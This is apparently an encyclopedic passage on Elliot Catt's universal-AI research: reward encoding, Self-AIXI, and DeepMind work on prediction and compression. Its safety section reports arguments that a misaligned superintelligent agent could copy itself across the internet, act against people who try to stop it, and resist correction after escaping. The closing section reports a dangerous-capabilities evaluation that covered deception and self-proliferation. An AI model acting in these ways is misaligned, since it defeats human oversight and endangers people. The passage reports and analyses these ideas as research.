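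Catt and colleagues proved that the switch to bits doesn't change the value of an action if the agent receives zero reward until the action is complete and measures time in complete actions. Their method also handles several tasks at once. Averaging the models for eight games lengthens the codes for a whole history by at most three bits in total, and it soon becomes clear from the history which game the agent is playing. But the paper has no experiments with a learning agent, so in 2022 the practical benefit was still a conjecture. A further chapter, unpublished at the time, combines the encoding with a method for estimating future rewards and contains a proof that the estimates converge, but it has no experiments either.

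### When one bit of reward is enough

Rewards can be bits too. Suppose an environment pays a reward of 0.7. Replace this with a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the average stays the same. If earlier rewards affect neither what the environment does next nor what the agent does, the expected total is also unchanged. That covers the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which the future depends on a current state, even if the agent can't see all of it. (Catt's formal definition for this theorem gives probabilities that add up to more than 1 when there are several possible observations, but the coin-toss version avoids the problem.)

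Converting a reward to one bit loses information when the size of the reward predicts later rewards. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1. After a 0, the agent gets 1 on every later step. After a 1/2, it averages 2/3 per step, and after a 1, it averages 1/3. With rewards discounted by 10% per step, the later rewards are worth 10, 6.7 and 3.3 in total. Any rule that turns the first reward into one bit must give two of the three rewards the same bit, so no function of the converted history can give the right value for all three.

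A Bayesian agent can still learn to predict the bits. If a fixed rule turns a computable environment's rewards into bits, the result is also a computable environment, so the agent's mixture already contains it. (The thesis has a longer proof, but it uses a different environment for each sequence of rewards, so it doesn't supply the single constant that the theorem needs.) Catt's abstract goes further, describing the agent's learning ability as independent of the choice of rewards. This is true of predicting the bits, but in the counterexample even perfect predictions of the bits don't reveal which reward came first.

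Sending each reward as several bits over several steps keeps more information, but the bits need different weights. As binary numbers, 100 is larger than 011. An agent that just adds up the bits gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second, so it prefers the smaller reward. Catt solves this by halving the weight of each successive bit.

Catt declares a major contribution to every section of the papers on complexity, actions and rewards.

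### The 2024 textbook

The textbook was one of the main projects of Catt's doctorate. It was too long to include in the thesis, so he included an adapted version of its first chapter. He cited the draft in 2022 with his own name first and Quarel's second, and declared a major contribution to all its chapters. The published order is Hutter, Quarel and Catt, but neither order shows who wrote which parts.

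The 516-page book came out in May 2024 and has 16 chapters in six parts. The first part contains an introduction and a long background chapter. The second covers prediction, and the third covers AIXI, other universal agents and what happens when several agents interact. The fourth is about approximations. The fifth presents an alternative, feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to summarise its history as a manageable set of states and then uses them to plan. The last part discusses safety and philosophy.

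Hutter and colleagues wrote the textbook for late undergraduates and describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's earlier book on the theory. It explains the prerequisites more gently and adds twenty years of results, along with pseudocode and links to programs in Java and C.

The publisher's page for the textbook by Hutter and colleagues carries four endorsements. Shane Legg recommends the book to anyone interested in defining and studying artificial superintelligence mathematically. Jürgen Schmidhuber calls it important and timely, Roman Yampolskiy calls it "seminal work", and Alan Dix praises its theoretical depth. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and two of these endorsers have close ties to Hutter. Legg co-founded DeepMind, where Hutter and Catt worked, and Schmidhuber is scientific director of the Swiss institute where Hutter spent six years. Cole Wyeth's series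 of posts *AIXI Agent Foundations* also refers readers to Hutter's two books for a full introduction, but Wyeth is a coauthor of Hutter's.

### Safety and open problems

The safety discussion in Catt's thesis comes from the draft textbook, so it represents a joint view. In it, Catt and his coauthors wrote in 2022 that AGI was "still very much in the theory stage", but they took its dangers seriously. They warned that a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, unlike a nuclear weapon, could make its own plans, copy itself across the internet and act against anyone who might stop it. Giving the agent a simple goal would not remove the danger, because an agent told to maximise happiness might forcibly stimulate people's pleasure centres, and one told to remove all suffering might kill everything that can suffer.

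They also argued that nobody could correct such an agent after it escaped, because a change of goal wouldn't serve its current goal. This is plausible for an agent with a fixed goal that it fully knows. But the robot in the off-switch game is unsure what people want, which can give it a reason to accept correction. They ended the chapter's discussion by asking whether such machines would deserve rights and whether making them work for us would amount to servitude, and didn't claim to have answers.

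Their main proposal was to use AIXI as a model of how an AGI would behave, even if nobody understands the AGI's inner workings. This worked fairly well for the dangers of exploration, since the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents applies however an agent is built. AIXI is less suited to questions about an agent that modifies or protects its own hardware, because AIXI's hardware isn't part of its world.

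The unpublished chapter with Veness and others describes a language model without a goal as a very sophisticated tool. It also warns that a model trained in advance on expert play doesn't learn from its own experience, so it will never become optimal unless it starts out that way. This was an argument for combining language models with reinforcement learning, and encoding actions as bits was one way to do it.

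Catt closes the thesis with six open problems. He wanted better approximations of AIXI, computer-checked proofs about it, a version of it that learns the value of actions without modelling the environment, a more general method for estimating rewards, and a single scheme for turning actions, observations and rewards into bits. The sixth problem is to find out how far Inq and Mentee are from being computable. He suspected that Inq's stronger guarantee may make it even less computable than AIXI.

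## Research at Google DeepMind

One of the open problems in Catt's thesis was finding better approximations of AIXI. The following year, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) proposed replacing AIXI's planning with prediction. Catt is the first of its eight authors, all at Google DeepMind, and the paper doesn't list individual contributions.

AIXI plans from scratch at every step and then discards the results. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero reused their searches by training a neural network to predict the moves each search had chosen, so that later searches started from better guesses. This worked very well in practice, but there was little theory to explain when it should lead to optimal play. Catt and colleagues took this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and plans only one step ahead.

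### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Self-AIXI has the same mixture over environments as AIXI, ξ. It also has a mixture over policies, ζ, which predicts what the agent itself will do. The agent updates ζ after each of its own actions, just as it updates ξ after each percept. To choose its next action after a history h, it estimates

Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward after action a, with percepts predicted by ξ and later actions by ζ

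for each possible action a, and takes the one with the highest Q. AIXI does the same calculation, except that it assumes every later action will be the best one available.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent on an island. The agent can stay, or it can jump into the water and swim to a better island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0, AIXI values jumping at 1 because it will choose to swim.

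Self-AIXI first has to estimate how likely it is to swim. Suppose ζ contains one policy that swims 90% of the time and one that swims 10% of the time, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The predicted chance of swimming is 0.6, so jumping is worth 0.6 and the agent jumps. Once in the water, it swims because swimming is better than sinking. This action raises the first policy's weight to about 0.94. If the agent faces the same choice again, it will predict a 0.85 chance of swimming, so the value it assigns to jumping will rise from 0.6 to 0.85.

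The possible futures branch as much for Self-AIXI as for AIXI, but Self-AIXI saves computation because it needs only their average, which random sampling can estimate. If values lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 sampled futures usually give an action's value to within 0.01, however many branches there are. AIXI can't take a simple average because the value of each branch depends on finding the best action at every later step.

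### When Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the highest value achievable under ξ shrinks to zero, given three conditions:

- The mixture over environments includes the real environment.
- The mixture over policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy.
- The policy is "sensible off-policy", which limits how much the agent could be underestimating its prospects after actions it doesn't take.

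The swimmer violates the condition on policies. It swims every time, but the predicted chance of swimming can never rise above 0.9, because neither policy in ζ always swims. Adding the missing policy may not help, because it changes ζ and therefore the values of the actions. The agent may then act differently, and its new behaviour may again be missing from the mixture. Catt and colleagues left the search for a suitable class of policies to future work.

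The off-policy condition limits Δ, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of continuing as the self-model predicts. The expected Δ after the next action that makes it largest may be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the action the agent actually takes, where 1 + α must be less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If rewards lose 10% of their value per step, γ is 0.9, and the largest expected gap may be at most 11% larger than the one after the agent's actual action.

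The proof uses this to turn a fact about single actions into one about the whole future. In time the self-model predicts the agent well, so picking the best next action gains less than some small amount β over carrying on as predicted. The expected gap then satisfies

Δ < β + γ(1 + α)Δ, and therefore Δ < β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the gap is less than about 18β, and β goes to zero.

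If the swimmer's two weights are swapped, the predicted chance of swimming falls to 0.4, so jumping looks worse than staying and the agent stays. If both policies predicted that equally well, their weights don't change, and the agent will never find out that it would have swum. The gap is 0.6 after jumping and at most 0.5 after staying. The first is at least 20% larger than the second, which breaks the 11% limit.

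Wyeth therefore objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", since it amounts to knowing that you would swim if you jumped in, without ever having jumped. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. The example of the swimmer doesn't seem very exotic, so the conjecture was probably too optimistic.

Even where the theorem applies, an agent that matches AIXI may still act suboptimally, because AIXI itself can stop exploring too early. The theorem also measures value by the agent's beliefs. To show that Self-AIXI gets as much reward as AIXI in the real environment, Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's experience would also let it predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over.

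Self-AIXI is still incomputable. Its universal form uses one mixture of every computable environment and another of every computable policy, and no program can compute either. Sampling futures takes little computation only when the predictions to sample from are already available.

### A small test

Catt and colleagues tested the idea on the approximation of AIXI that combines context tree weighting with Monte Carlo tree search. The original version fills in the later part of each simulated future with random actions. Their version used a second context tree to predict the agent's own actions instead. Each agent played five small games for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulated futures per decision. These are the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

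| Game | Random actions | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The agent with self-prediction did clearly better in three games, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. They ran each agent only once per game, so some of this could be luck. Both agents also used tree search, so the test is better evidence that a self-model helps a planner than that it can replace planning. The original agent can also reach optimal play with more data and computation.

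Catt and colleagues hoped that large language models could eventually serve as the predictors. They also listed safety advantages, mainly that people could inspect the agent's self-model separately from its beliefs about the world. But they conceded that both the guarantees and the interpretability are lost if the self-predictor is a black box, as today's language models largely are.

### Repairs and extensions, 2025–2026

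Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI. They used a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device behind reflective AIXI. If a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 and then does the opposite, any fixed answer is wrong. But the oracle can answer yes at random half the time, and the program then outputs 1 half the time. Random answers like these also let a self-predicting agent have consistent beliefs about itself, so its policy can be added to the mixture without causing an endless regress.

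They also corrected the printed formula for Q, which uses the policies' weights from before the action being considered. When an agent predicts what it would do after jumping, it should give more weight to policies that tend to jump. They did not prove the off-policy condition, and noted that nobody had shown it for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth tried to replace it with an assumption of self-trust, but later marked the resulting theorem as broken.

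Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random on a small, fixed fraction of steps. The agent will then eventually try actions it had wrongly avoided and discover that they work. Kim and Lee proved that this agent's value eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable in every environment it considers, with the margin depending on how often it acts at random. The mixture of policies must still contain the agent's own policy, which reflective oracles can ensure.

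This guarantee is stronger than matching AIXI, but it brings back the danger that Cohen, Catt and Hutter had found in agents that never stop exploring, which is that they will occasionally harm themselves by accident.

Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, an agent that was inspired by Self-AIXI and has no model of its environment. It predicts its future reward directly from its history and a proposed action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for occasional random actions. This answers another open problem from Catt's thesis, which was to find a universal agent that learns the value of actions without modelling the environment. Under the theorem, AIQI must act at random on at most one step in 1,000 to come within 0.1 of the best value when rewards are discounted by 10% per step. Unlike AIXI, it may fail to learn good behaviour from a history that another policy produced.

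Although Self-AIXI models itself, Wyeth and Hutter point out that it still treats agent and environment as independent, giving each pair of policy π and environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν)). At the outset, then, it can't infer anything about the environment from its own choices, even if the environment contains a copy of it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter coauthored but Catt did not, dropped the independence assumption. Its agents have a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions along with everything else. A universe with two copies of one agent takes a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives more weight to universes with similar agents.

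This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If your choice is no evidence of what the other player will choose, defecting is always better. If you think there is a 90% chance that the other player will choose as you do, you can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that cooperating is then the rational choice. Causal decision theorists would disagree, since your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

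Wyeth suggests that the two designs differ less than they seem to if both use reflective oracles. Each mixture then gives some weight to the other, so Self-AIXI can learn from experience that its choices and its environment are connected. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) reinterpret one of Self-AIXI's terms as a drive toward empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what it later perceives.

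### Training networks on random programs

Catt's other DeepMind papers report joint work and have different first authors. In several, the teams studied how closely an ordinary neural network can approximate the ideal predictors of UAI.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran each for a limited number of steps, and used the outputs as training sequences. The networks had to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

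This approximates Solomonoff's method because the training score penalises a network by −log p when it gave probability p to the symbol that came next. If three quarters of the training sequences that begin 0101 continue with 0, the best prediction after 0101 is a 75% chance of 0. Random generation also favours short programs, as coin tosses do in Solomonoff's prior. The predictions of a network that did as well as possible on these sequences would therefore combine those of all the programs that fit, with more weight on the simpler ones, within the limits on running time and length.

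The researchers compared several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind modern language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory). They also tested the networks on two other kinds of data. One came from sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The other came from tasks, such as reversing a string, that need different kinds of memory.

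Larger networks generally did better. Large transformers and LSTMs came close to context tree weighting on the data suited to it, and networks trained on random programs transferred some of what they had learned to the other tasks. Solomonoff induction is incomputable, so the researchers could not measure how close the networks came to it. They used a loose bound on its error instead, which a network can beat without being near the ideal.

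*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar method on data sources whose statistics change at unknown times. The trained networks came close to the known optimal predictors, as if inferring when the changes happened.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used 15 tasks, sorted by the kind of memory they require, to test whether networks trained on short inputs could handle longer ones. Transformers often failed even on fairly simple tasks, and only networks with an added memory, such as a stack or tape, generalised on the harder ones.

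### Prediction as compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) applied this old result to large language models, using the same arithmetic coding that Catt had used for actions.

Arithmetic coding turns a message into a part of the interval from 0 to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each, A gets the lower half of the interval, B the next quarter and C the last. To encode AB, the method divides A's half, from 0 to 1/2, in the same proportions, so B's share runs from 1/4 to 3/8. The numbers in this range are exactly those whose binary expansion starts with 0.010, so the code is 010.

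The width of the final interval is the probability of the message, here 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Each extra bit halves the interval that a code can pick out, so an interval of width p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is 3 here. A symbol with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/4 adds two. A symbol with probability 0.9 adds only about 0.15 bits, because the method rounds up once for the whole message instead of once per symbol. The model can change its probabilities after every symbol, as long as the decoder runs the same model.

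The researchers used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained mostly on text. It nevertheless compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them, according to the abstract in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*:

| Data | Chinchilla | Specialised format |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

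These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decode the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each test set was about one gigabyte. Including the model would make the total about 140 times the size of the original data. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would beat PNG only for collections of more than about 930 gigabytes of images. Much smaller transformers trained on Wikipedia beat the standard compressor gzip on text with their parameters included, but did poorly on images and audio.

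The results are good evidence that Chinchilla can pick up patterns in unfamiliar data, but they don't make it a practical compressor. A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding one letter to a text lengthens the compressed file less than adding another, we can treat the first letter as more probable. The researchers used gzip this way to generate new data.

### Chess without search

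Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate the move evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, on positions from 10 million games. The network reached grandmaster strength in online blitz games without searching ahead. The paper was first called *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, but ML Anthology lists its final title as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The new title is more accurate because Stockfish had already searched ahead to produce the evaluations used in training.

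### Dangerous capabilities

Catt was also one of 27 authors of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues published in March 2024. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread and sustain itself without human help) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. In 2025, however, Google reported that the later Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Catt's name also appears in the very long author list of Google's report on the first Gemini models, but this doesn't show what he worked on.
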